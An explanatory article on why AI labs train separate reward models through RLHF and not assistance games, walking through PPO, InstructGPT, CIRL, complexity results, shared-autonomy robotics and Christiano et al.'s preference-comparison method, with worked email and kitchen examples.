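# Why AI labs train a reward model separately instead of solving assistance games

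## Two designs for learning what people want

AI assistants need a goal, but usually nobody can write that goal down in full. A helpful answer, for example, is easier to recognise than to define. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have worked on two ways for an assistant to learn its goal from people. In the first, developers collect human judgements of the assistant's behaviour, fit a model that turns such judgements into a score, and train the assistant to score well. For language models (neural networks that produce text), this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the second, called an assistance game, a human and an assistant cooperate for a shared reward. At the start only the human knows what earns that reward, and the assistant has to find out while it is already helping.

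AI labs adopted RLHF, while assistance games stayed mostly in academic papers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF with enabling the success of ChatGPT and describes it as now one component of post-training, the series of stages that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) favour assistance games, but in *AssistanceZero* they still call the games a poorly studied way to train assistants. Whether practical obstacles explain this difference depends on what each design requires of its builders, which a small everyday example can show.

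### An assistant that drafts replies

Maria uses a program that drafts replies to her email, and she edits each draft before sending it. She likes short, casual notes to her family and a formal tone with colleagues, but she has never told the program this. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) tested a very similar setup in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. OpenAI's GPT-4 played the user, with hidden preferences that varied by type of message: informal and without a closing for news to friends, structured and respectful for a report to superiors. In each round, the researchers counted the small text changes the user made to the assistant's draft. Over 200 rounds, an assistant that inferred a written description of the user's preferences from past edits needed fewer changes in total than the alternatives the researchers tried.

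The program is an agent, meaning that it observes a situation (the incoming message) and takes an action (a draft). Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose its next action. A reward is a number that measures how good the result was, such as minus the number of edits Maria makes. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions with higher rewards more likely.

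Reinforcement learning needs a source of reward. In chess, the rules supply it. When the goal is to match Maria's taste, only Maria can supply it, and she would have to read every trial draft, of which there may be an enormous number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) argues that using human feedback directly as the reward would take too much human time for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

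One training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), recurs throughout this history. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO repeatedly uses the current policy to collect a batch of experience, then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers that of the others. One batch supports only a modest change, and a large update can ruin a working policy. PPO therefore removes the incentive to move any action's probability more than a set fraction, such as 20 per cent, from its value at the start of the batch. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, the version with this limit averaged 0.82. The version without it averaged −0.39, mostly because it failed badly on one task. OpenAI made PPO its default reinforcement learning algorithm, citing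 ease of use and good performance. PPO works the same way whatever the source of the reward, which is important for the design that labs adopted.

### The decoupled pipeline

RLHF gets around the shortage of people like Maria by using a reward model in their place during training. The reward model is a network trained on human judgements to score an agent's behaviour. Developers gather the judgements, fit the reward model and train the policy in separate steps, which makes this a decoupled pipeline. For the email program, it would work as follows.

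1. Developers take a set of incoming messages, have a language model write two or more replies to each, and ask people which reply is better. Out of this comes a collection of preference comparisons, each of them one human judgement about which of two outputs is better.
2. Developers fit the reward model to the comparisons, using a standard statistical formula for paired choices. The product is a network that takes a message and a reply and returns a score, higher for replies that people would tend to prefer.
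3. A reinforcement learning algorithm, typically PPO, takes the reward model, a starting policy and a supply of messages that no human has labelled. The policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy. The product is the trained assistant.

The best-known early instance is InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who ranked model outputs to supply the reward model's data, which covered 33,000 prompts. PPO then ran on 31,000 further prompts with no human labels at all. (The paper numbers its steps differently. Its step 1 is a preliminary round in which the model learns from answers that people wrote, and its step 2 covers both collecting comparisons and fitting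 the reward model.)

Developers can repeat the steps by gathering new comparisons on the improved policy, refitting the reward model and training again, though most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through PPO. The preferences used in training are those of particular people, mostly the labellers and the researchers, according to the paper. A pipeline built this way would train Maria's program on what hired readers think of replies to messages like hers, and her own taste could affect the replies only through what she typed.

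A reward model can be trained separately from the policy but at the same time. In the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, which trained agents for video games and simulated robots, three processes ran at once: a human judge compared short clips of the policy's behaviour, the comparisons were used to train the reward model, and the updated reward model was used to train the policy. These processes were separate because each had its own task and passed a well-defined output to the next.

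### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from a different picture, in which the human is a player. The title refers to inverse reinforcement learning, the practice of watching someone act and inferring which reward they are pursuing; the cooperative version, CIRL for short, is another name for the assistance game. A human **H** and an assistant **R** (for "robot") act in the same environment. At each step both observe the state $s$, choose actions $a^H$ and $a^R$, and receive the same reward

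$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta).$$

The reward parameter $\theta$ represents what the human wants. The human observes it at the start and the assistant never does, though both know how likely each possible $\theta$ was beforehand. In Maria's case, $\theta$ is her taste, $a^R$ is a draft or a question, and $a^H$ is an edit or an answer. The assistant has to infer $\theta$ from her actions. The formulation has barely changed a decade later. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, a 2026 conference paper by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies an informed agent and an uninformed one who interact repeatedly for a common reward.

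A solution assigns a policy to each player. With $\pi_H$ for the human's policy and $\pi_R$ for the assistant's, the quantity to maximise is the expected total reward

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right],$$

where $t$ counts the steps and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. The pair that maximises $J$ is the optimal joint policy. It may have the human behave in ways that would be wasteful alone, such as going out of her way to show the assistant what she likes. Real people do not take their policy from a computer, however, so researchers often settle for something more modest. They fix one human model, meaning a mathematical or learned prediction of what a person will do given their goal and the situation, and look for the best response to it: the assistant policy that makes $J$ as large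 as possible while the human model stays as it is.

Holding the human model fixed turns the game into a problem with a single decision-maker, because the human becomes part of the assistant's environment. The assistant still cannot see the human's goal. The standard model for such a problem is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent makes a sequence of choices while part of the state is hidden from it. The assistant's belief is its probability distribution over the human's possible goals.

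Two goals are enough to show the mechanics. Suppose Maria has a new correspondent and wants either a formal or a casual tone with him, and the assistant starts at 50 per cent for each. Its first draft opens with "Dear Dr Weber", and she deletes the greeting. Say the human model predicts that she would do this 80 per cent of the time if she wanted a casual tone and 20 per cent of the time if she wanted a formal one. By Bayes' rule the belief in "casual" rises to

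$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8,$$

and after a second deletion on another draft to about 0.94.

Suppose a draft in the right tone is worth 1, a draft in the wrong tone is worth −1, and asking Maria a question, which she answers truthfully, subtracts 0.3 for the annoyance. Asking before the next draft always yields 0.7. Guessing yields an expected 0 at the opening belief, 0.6 after one deletion and 0.88 after two. So to get the most from a single draft, the assistant should ask when its belief is 0.5 or 0.8, and stop asking once its belief passes 0.85. Because asking is one of the assistant's available actions, it needs no separate rule for when to ask. It asks when the expected improvement in the draft outweighs the annoyance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in any such game some optimal pair of policies depends only on the visible state and the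 assistant's belief, so the assistant can discard the rest of the history.

Researchers have trained agents on games about this small. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), two agents on a grid collect objects of two classes. Both get +1 for each object of the target class and −1 for any other, but only one of them knows the target. In a similar experiment in *Training an Interactive Helper* (2019), the informed agent stayed put when the first object to appear was of the wrong class, and the helper inferred from this that the other class was the good one. Alone, the informed agent made about 29 moves per episode for an average reward of 5.99 out of an expected maximum of 10. With the helper, it made about 4 moves and the reward rose to 9.29. But the informed agent was also a trained program, so the two could settle on conventions that a person would have no reason to follow.

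### Where the two designs part

The decoupled pipeline uses one module to learn what people want and another to act on it, while an assistance game uses a single policy for both. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who has written on both approaches, described the contrast this way in an interview on the podcast TalkRL. Only the single policy can make a plan that relies on learning something later.

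The separation also affects what gets learned. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) points out that most earlier methods that infer a reward and then act on it question people without considering what the machine will need to do next. Labellers in a decoupled pipeline may spend an afternoon on the tone of condolence letters that Maria will never send, while no one considers the person she is writing to.

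The two designs overlap in two ways. First, Shah distinguished how developers train a system from how the trained system acts. If labellers prefer a reply that first asks about tone, RLHF can produce a policy that asks, and so behaves much like a player in an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues doubt that this happens much in practice, because training on ratings of single replies discourages clarifying questions. Second, Christiano and colleagues noted that their own method could count as a special case of CIRL in which the human can only state preferences. On that view, the labs use a very restricted version of the assistance game rather than rejecting it, and the question is why they restrict it.

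### What each design asks of its builders

The most obvious practical difference is computation. Once a reward model exists, the rest is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and Christiano and colleagues observed that any algorithm suited to the domain can be used. An assistance game leaves a POMDP, in which the assistant must weigh each action's immediate effect and what it might reveal about the person's goals. Solving it took two lines of arithmetic for Maria's two tones, but there may be astronomically many realistic goals, and theorists regard exact solutions for them as intractable.

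The two designs also differ in how much human time they need. In the pipeline, people read and compare drafts, and the reward model then scores as many new drafts as the training run requires. In the game, the human moves at every step, so training with real people would need someone present for the entire run. Researchers use a model of a human instead, which saves time but raises the question of how much they must know about people.

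A reward model only has to predict which of two finished replies a person would pick, whereas a human model has to predict what she will do in any situation the assistant brings about, for every goal she might have. The 80 and 20 per cent in the example were assumptions of this kind. If Maria deletes every greeting out of haste, whatever tone she wants, her deletions carry no information about tone. The assistant's belief should then have stayed at 50 per cent, and its confidence would be unfounded. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues identified two obstacles that had kept assistance games a minority pursuit, the need for an accurate human model and the burden of computation. This is a later diagnosis by people trying to revive the games, not a reason the developers of RLHF gave when they chose their design.

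Engineers also care about which parts they can test or replace alone. They can score a few drafts with a reward model before any policy exists. They can replace PPO with another algorithm and keep the reward model, or refit the reward model without changing the training code. A best response has fewer parts that can be tested or replaced alone. If it writes to Dr Weber in the wrong tone, the fault may lie in the starting probabilities, the human model or the planning. Correcting the human model also changes the best response, so the policy needs training again. Researchers can still test the human model alone by checking its predictions against records of what real people did.

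## 2014 to 2018: Computing a joint policy for human and assistant

Maria's example has only two tones and a single draft. A useful assistant has to handle many more goals and steps, and the person it works with may behave differently because the assistant is there. Between 2014 and 2018, researchers worked out how fast the computation grows with each of these factors and found ways to reduce that growth.

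### A hidden goal and a fixed user

The simplest version treats the user as part of the environment. In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent sees the complete state and picks an action, and the state then changes with known probabilities. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, hid one component of the state, the user's goal, and called the result a hidden-goal MDP:

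$$\langle S, G, A, A', T, R, \pi, I_S, I_G \rangle.$$

Here $S$ is the set of world states and $G$ is a finite set of goals, such as the dishes a cook might want or the folders a computer user might be looking for. $A$ and $A'$ are the actions of the user and the assistant, $T$ gives the probabilities of moving between states, $R$ is the reward, and $I_S$ and $I_G$ are the starting probabilities of states and goals. The user's policy, $\pi$, gives the probability of each action she might take next, given the state and her goal. She may make mistakes, but her policy is fixed and does not depend on the assistant's belief.

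If the assistant knew the goal, it would face an ordinary MDP, which computers solve efficiently. Fern and colleagues proved that hiding the goal makes the problem PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the work takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and theorists generally expect that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for them. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis had proved in 1987 that POMDPs in general are PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is limited. So even if the assistant is uncertain only about one unchanging goal, its problem is as hard in the worst case as any other POMDP with limited steps. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 2003 that without such a limit, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a POMDP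 has a policy of a given value.

The worst case is unusual, though. In the proof, the user secretly picks one clause of a logical formula. The user and assistant then take turns setting the formula's variables to true or false, with the user choosing by coin toss. The assistant earns a reward if the secret clause is true at the end. The user's moves reveal nothing about the clause until it is too late, so the assistant can guarantee the reward only if its settings make every clause true however the coin lands. Fern and colleagues called such cases pathological. Someone looking for a folder, by contrast, usually reveals which one within a few clicks.

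They apply this to a restricted model where the assistant proposes the user's next action and the user can ignore a bad proposal without penalty. Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete, but the assistant does nearly as well by proposing the action that suits the largest share of the goals that are still possible. Each rejected proposal eliminates at least half of the remaining probability, so with $|G|$ equally likely goals the user rejects at most $\log_2 |G|$ proposals, which is seven for 226 goals. The hardness theorem therefore rules out an efficient exact method that works in every case, but it doesn't show that being helpful in an ordinary case is hard.

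For richer tasks the team used a heuristic. Let $Q_g(s,a)$ be the total reward the assistant can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts optimally, knowing that the goal is $g$. Computing it means solving one MDP per goal. The assistant then picks the action with the highest average over its belief:

$$\sum_{g} P(g)\, Q_g(s,a).$$

General POMDP solvers were too slow because the assistant kept refining its model of the user and would have had to solve a new POMDP each time. The team used a heuristic to choose the assistant's actions instead. In a game with 245 states, 12 students walked through a grid of closed doors while the assistant opened doors for them. They needed 339 actions in total, compared with 750 for perfect play without help. In simulation, looking three steps ahead raised the savings from about 54 to 62 per cent, but increased the time per decision from 0.03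 to 2.6 seconds. The team also simulated users opening and saving files among 226 folders, a problem with more than a hundred million states. By comparison, the POMDP that another group had solved exactly, for a system that prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands, had 1,280 states. The simulated users needed 1.23 clicks on average with the assistant and 1.37 with an existing prediction program.

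### Helping before the goal is clear

Robotics researchers also had to help users whose goals were hidden, but with less time to compute, since a robot arm has to respond many times a second. The usual method was to predict the user's goal and start helping once the prediction was confident. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), which extends *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), calls this "predict-then-act". Like the decoupled pipeline, this method uses one component to learn and another to act, but both run within a single task that lasts seconds.

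Its weakness is the wait. On a cluttered table the goal may stay unclear until the user has almost reached it, while some movements would help with every likely goal. Javdani and colleagues therefore treated the goal as the hidden part of a POMDP and had the robot minimise expected cost from the first moment. Positions and movements vary continuously, which puts an exact solution out of reach, so they used an approximation known as hindsight optimization:

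$$V^{HS}(b) = \sum_g b(g)\, V_g(x) \;\le\; V^*(b).$$

$V^*(b)$ is the true expected cost under belief $b$ for a robot that must choose one policy without knowing the goal. $V_g(x)$ is the cost from position $x$ when the goal is known to be $g$. The average of $V_g(x)$ over the goals is never higher than the true cost, because it uses the ideal policy for each goal, as if the robot would learn the goal at the next step. Fern and colleagues used the same averaging, but with rewards instead of costs.

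A robot that plans this way never acts just to learn. Maria's assistant would never take the 0.3 penalty for asking about tone, because waiting one step would look just as informative and carry no penalty. Javdani and colleagues accepted this because a person holding a joystick constantly supplies information, and because earlier studies had found that people get frustrated when a machine treats them as a source of answers. To simplify further, they assumed that users pursue their goal without regard to the robot's help and, when computing costs, that the robot would finish the task alone. With a simple hand-written cost function, the robot could then update its actions 50 times a second.

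In the main test, 22 people used a joystick to guide a robot arm holding a fork towards one of three bites of food. The predict-then-act method took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to help, and it helped only 31 per cent of the time. It was not significantly faster than no assistance. The POMDP method turned the fork downwards and moved it closer to all three bites from the start. People finished sooner with it than with either alternative, and they ranked it above predict-then-act.

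Two other experiments gave less clear results. Ten people who used the system to pick up objects were faster with the POMDP method but tended to prefer the older one, though not significantly, and one complained that the new method had "a mind of its own". In a gift-wrapping task with a two-armed robot, the POMDP method reduced the time people spent idle and the time they spent colliding with the robot, but the total times were mixed. Once the predict-then-act system had settled on a goal, it could use a better motion planner to reach it. Separating prediction from action has the practical benefit that the system can act using the best method available for a known goal.

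The picking-up experiment also gave evidence against the assumption that users ignore the robot. Some users who liked the new method changed their strategy. They let the robot do most of the moving and used the joystick only to correct it. A model that treats the user's behavior as fixed cannot represent this change.

### When the human plans too

An assistance game can represent it, because the human is a player who may plan around the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the game as

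$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^H, \mathcal{A}^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle,$$

where $\mathcal{S}$, $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$ are the sets of visible states and of the two players' actions, and $\Theta$ is the set of possible $\theta$. $T$ gives the probability of each next state after both have acted, and $P_0$ that of each starting state and $\theta$. Compared with a hidden-goal MDP, the user's policy $\pi$ is missing. The solution has to supply it.

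Maria's assistant could update its belief because its human model supplied the chances that she would delete a greeting. In the two-player problem, those chances have to be computed as part of the solution. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes it as a distinctive feature of assistance games that the change in the assistant's belief depends on the whole human policy as well as on the action the assistant observes.

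A CIRL game is a type of decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, in which several agents share a reward but each acts on its own observations. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2000, proved that solving a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents and a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm and most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

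Counting policies shows how a double exponential arises. An agent that sees one of two signals at each of ten steps can have any of 2,046 histories, and a policy must specify an action for each. With two possible actions, one agent alone has $2^{2046}$ policies, and the other agent's best policy depends on which of these the first agent uses.

The proof builds on a puzzle about tiling a floor, with rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. Bernstein and colleagues turned the puzzle into a game for two agents. The environment picks two squares of the floor at random and reveals one to each agent. Each agent names a tile, and the pair loses if the two tiles could not belong to the same correct floor. Neither agent knows the other's square, so they can be certain of never losing only if they have agreed beforehand on a complete, correct floor. Revealing the squares takes very few steps,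 so a game of 40 steps already covers a floor of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, or more than a million tiles.

Computing a joint policy for two agents is hard because each has information the other lacks. In a CIRL game, the only private information is the human's $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues exploited this with a method from control theory. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) had shown how to replace several decision-makers with one imaginary coordinator, who knows only what they all know and gives each of them a rule for turning private information into an action.

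At each step of the assistance game, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and the human a decision rule $\delta^H: \Theta \to \mathcal{A}^H$. In a cooking game, the rule might be "fetch tomatoes if you want soup, fetch bread if you want a sandwich", which the human applies to the meal she wants. The coordinator is then a single decision-maker who cannot see $\theta$, so its problem is a POMDP. The hidden state has only $|\mathcal{S}| \cdot |\Theta|$ possible values, whereas in a general Dec-POMDP the coordinator would also have to track every agent's private history. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that for any pair of policies in the game, some policy in this POMDP earns the same total reward.

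The construction also explains why the assistant needs only its belief and the visible state. The coordinator issued the rule, so it knows what the human would have done under each $\theta$. After observing $a^H$ it crosses out every $\theta$ for which the rule prescribed something else and rescales the rest:

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\cdot \mathbb{1}\left[\delta^H(\theta) = a^H\right].$$

If the human was following the rule above and fetches tomatoes, the belief in soup becomes 1. Fetching bread doesn't change the belief if the rule was "fetch bread either way". The next state and all future rewards depend on the past only through $s$ and this updated belief. The assistant sees everything the coordinator sees, so it can keep track of the same belief itself.

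The paper warned that the reduction does not make the game easy. POMDPs are already hard, this one has a much larger set of actions, and a central computation assumes that someone can program both players, which the paper called "clearly infeasible in reality". Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, later described assistance games as computationally similar to POMDPs. That makes them much easier than general Dec-POMDPs, but they still belong to a class of problems that nobody can solve exactly at scale.

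### Counting the combined actions

The larger set of actions proved to be the immediate obstacle. At every step the coordinator chooses one action for the assistant and one complete rule for the human. There are $|\mathcal{A}^H|^{|\Theta|}$ such rules, because each possible $\theta$ can go with any human action, so the POMDP has

$$|\mathcal{A}^H|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |\mathcal{A}^R|$$

actions. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrated the problem with a kitchen. A human wants one of several meals, and a robot does not know which. At each step each of them prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing, and both receive a reward of 1 if the right meal results.

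With two ingredients, each player has three actions. If there are two possible recipes, the human has $3^2 = 9$ possible rules for choosing an action based on the recipe. Pairing these with the assistant's three actions gives $9 \times 3 = 27$ combined actions. With the same two ingredients, three recipes give 81 combined actions and six give 2,187.

Planning involves much larger numbers. The standard exact method, value iteration, works backwards from the last step and builds conditional plans. Each plan specifies an action to take now and a further plan for each observation the assistant might make next, which here is one of the human's three actions. A two-step plan contains four choices of action, so 27 combined actions allow $27^4$, or about 530,000, possible two-step plans. With 81 there are 43 million, and with the 243 that four recipes require, about 3.5 billion. Value iteration discards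 inferior plans only after constructing them.

### Removing the human's rules from the search

Malik and colleagues noticed that the coordinator does not need to search through the human's rules. Value iteration works backwards, so when it evaluates a robot plan it already has the robot's response to every human action. The human knows $\theta$, so she can calculate how well each of her actions would turn out, and the planner can do the same calculation for her.

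Write $\sigma = (a^R, v)$ for a robot plan that takes action $a^R$ now and then follows plan $v(a^H)$ after seeing the human do $a^H$. Let $\alpha_\sigma(s)$ be the value of that plan in state $s$, where $s$ now includes $\theta$. For a human who chooses optimally, the modified update is

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s, a^H, a^R, s')\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s').$$

The planner takes a maximum over $a^H$ instead of searching over rules. Once the robot's plan is fixed, the human's best action when she wants soup doesn't depend on what she would do if she wanted a sandwich, so the planner can find the best action for each recipe separately. With six recipes and three actions in the two-ingredient kitchen, this takes 18 evaluations instead of a search through 729 rules. The planner uses the robot's belief only at the end, to average each plan's value over the possible states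 and pick the plan with the highest average.

The search now runs over $|\mathcal{A}^R|$ actions, and this kitchen has three of them however many recipes there are. Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is still optimal and that the computation in each step of value iteration falls by a factor of $|\mathcal{A}^H|^{|\Theta|}$. Their timings for two ingredients, on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, were as follows.

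| Recipes | Combined actions | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

Adding ingredients slowed both methods more than adding recipes did, because each ingredient gives both players another action. With three ingredients, the standard method had found no solution after two hours, while the modified method found one in five seconds.

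The same idea carries over to approximate solvers. Point-based value iteration computes values only at a sample of beliefs. Given an hour and five ingredients, the standard version found a policy worth 0, while the modified version reached the maximum of 0.9025 with five, six and seven ingredients. Another solver estimates values by random simulation. After 30,000 samples on a game with four ingredients and four recipes, its modified version averaged 0.63, against 0.43 for the original. The standard deviations were around 0.2, so this advantage is less certain than the timings for exact solvers. In the largest games, with six and seven ingredients, only the modified version solved the problem within 30,000 samples.

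The original reduction finds the right policy for the assistant only if the human is perfectly rational. The modified update also removes this assumption, because the planner can replace the maximum with any rule that turns the values of the human's actions into probabilities. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, in which the human picks an action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q_H)$, where $Q_H$ is the action's value to her and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. She must still take the robot's future responses into account when she values her actions. Studies of wrong human models examined more closely whether real people do this.

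### Teaching by choice of ingredient

Solving larger games let Malik and colleagues compare an optimal pair with one based on inverse reinforcement learning, in which the human behaves as she would alone and the robot plans its best response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already proved, with a small example about paperclips and staples, that acting as if alone can be the wrong way for the human to teach the robot. In the kitchen game with three ingredients, the optimal pair always made the right meal, while the other pair failed up to half the time.

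In one of the solved games, a human and a robot make either soup or a sandwich, and only the human knows which one she wants. Soup needs one unit of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes, while a sandwich needs one of meat and two of bread. The robot starts with meat. If the human acts as if she were alone, she picks at random among the ingredients her meal still allows, and the robot may stay unsure because bread goes into both meals. In the optimal pair of policies, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that she does not want soup. They can still finish the sandwich, because it needs only three units and the two players can prepare four in two rounds.

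The baseline robot already chose its actions under uncertainty with a single policy, so it was not a decoupled system. The losing pair lacked a human who teaches. The experiment therefore measures the value of teaching and does not compare assistance games with a separately trained reward model.

A further simulation tested how much the human's behaviour and the robot's training each affected success. The researchers trained robots on four different human models and paired each with four kinds of simulated human, in games with three ingredients and four recipes. When the human taught, the pair made the right meal in over 90 per cent of games, even if she made Boltzmann-style mistakes. When she acted as if alone, they succeeded in about 70 per cent of games if she was rational and 40 per cent if she was not. The robot's training made less difference. Averaged over the four kinds of human,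 robots that expected to be taught succeeded in about 77 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for a robot that expected a rational human acting as if alone. The latter robot succeeded in 100 per cent of games with a perfectly rational teacher.

So most of the benefit in this small kitchen came from the human, whose behaviour developers can't program. Malik and colleagues ran a pilot with 12 people to see whether real users would teach. Overall, the robot trained for a teaching human did only marginally better than the other robot. The two performed similarly with two, three or four recipes, but the robot trained for a teaching human did significantly better with five. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. But the researchers had told participants which robot was trained for a teaching human, which may have affected their behaviour and preferences. Most participants also had technical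 backgrounds. Many reported behaving much the same way with both robots, and one said she always chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. This suggests some people teach without prompting, at least when a task lasts two steps.

### What was solvable by 2018

The pilot lasted two steps because the team could solve longer games only approximately, and it did not want differences in solution quality to confuse the results. With the modified update, a computer could find an optimal pair of policies for six recipes and two ingredients in under a second. The approximate methods handled larger games, including a kitchen with about $10^{10}$ states. But those states were mainly combinations of ingredient quantities. There were still fewer than ten goals, and neither player ever had more than eight actions.

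The computation needed grew quickly as games gained more actions. The team also tested a game in which a scientist and a rover take turns collecting rocks on a five-by-five grid, and each action is a whole sequence of moves. When each player could make two moves per turn, the modified simulation method took up to two hours. The unmodified version ran out of memory when the rover could make more than one move per turn.

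The modified update removed the factor that came from the human's rules but left two others, because the planner still searches over the assistant's actions and still needs a list of every possible $\theta$. In a kitchen, there are few actions and few values of $\theta$. An assistant that writes email one word at a time from a 10,000-word vocabulary chooses among 10,000 actions at every step, and may need a hundred steps to finish a reply. Nobody has a list of everything Maria might want from it. Malik and colleagues wrote that they were still far from the "high dimensional and continuous real world".

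## 2017: A reward model trained apart from the agent

A year before the kitchen experiments, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents in far larger environments. They used Atari video games, where the agent sees only the screen, and simulated robots that can move in dozens of independent ways. They did not compute a policy for the human, so they avoided the rapid growth in combined actions seen in the kitchen experiments. But no person could watch everything the agent did.

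### Too much to watch

Each Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 steps per second. A judge watching eight hours a day would need almost four months to see it all. In some earlier systems, the agent learned only while a human trainer was giving feedback. Christiano and colleagues thought this approach was infeasible for Atari and far too expensive even for their simplest tasks, so they wanted to reduce the amount of feedback by several orders of magnitude.

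Demonstrations are another way to convey a goal, but they're hard to give to a robot whose body is nothing like a human's. Most people can still recognise a good backflip. The team therefore looked for a method that asks people only to recognise good behaviour, works with non-experts and takes little of their time.

### Three processes at once

The method keeps two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, and runs three processes in parallel.

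1. The policy plays, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn as much predicted reward as possible. Recordings of the play go to process 2.
2. A selection routine cuts clips of one to two seconds from the recordings and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell". The answers go to process 3.
3. A training routine fits the reward model to the answers and sends the updated model back to process 1.

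No process waits for the others, so the policy keeps learning from the current reward model while the person looks at slightly older clips.

For each Atari game, the team collected 500 comparisons of random play and trained the reward model on them before the policy began to learn, because an untrained reward model might have taught the policy bad habits that it could not unlearn. The team then asked for comparisons less often, at about half the initial rate after 5 million steps and about an eleventh by the end. The reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 answers, which gave enough weight to situations that the policy had only recently reached.

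Most of the judges were contractors. Before judging an Atari game, they played it for five minutes. They were instructed to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to consider only what they saw in the clip. They took three to five seconds on average to answer.

People needed a while to understand the situation in very short clips, so the team chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length. It asked people to compare clips rather than score them because their comparisons were more consistent. On the robotics tasks, a reward model trained to predict comparisons worked much better than one trained to predict scores. On Atari, neither was consistently better.

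### Turning choices into scores

The policy needs a number at every step, but the person only says which clip is better. A formula for paired choices links the two. Let $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ be two clips, each a sequence of observations $o_t$ and actions $a_t$, and let $\hat r$ be the reward model. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

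This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Chess ratings work similarly. The difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the probability that one beats the other.

Training chooses the reward model that makes the people's actual answers as probable as possible. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$L(\hat r) = -\sum_i \big( m_i \ln p_i + (1 - m_i) \ln (1 - p_i) \big).$$

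Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip of pair $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if she preferred the first clip, 0 if she preferred the second and 0.5 if she called it a tie. The team discarded pairs that a person could not compare.

Suppose the agent returns the ball in one clip of the table-tennis game Pong and misses it in another. The reward model's scores add up to 1.2 for the first clip and 0.2 for the second. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

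$$\frac{e^{1.2}}{e^{1.2} + e^{0.2}} \approx 0.73.$$

If she does prefer it, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or about 0.31. If she prefers the miss, the loss is about 1.31. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss, pushing on each total with a strength equal to the gap between her answer and the prediction. When she gives the expected answer, the gap is 0.27, and training moves the two totals slightly further apart. When she prefers the miss, the gap is 0.73, and training pushes the totals towards each other nearly three times as hard.

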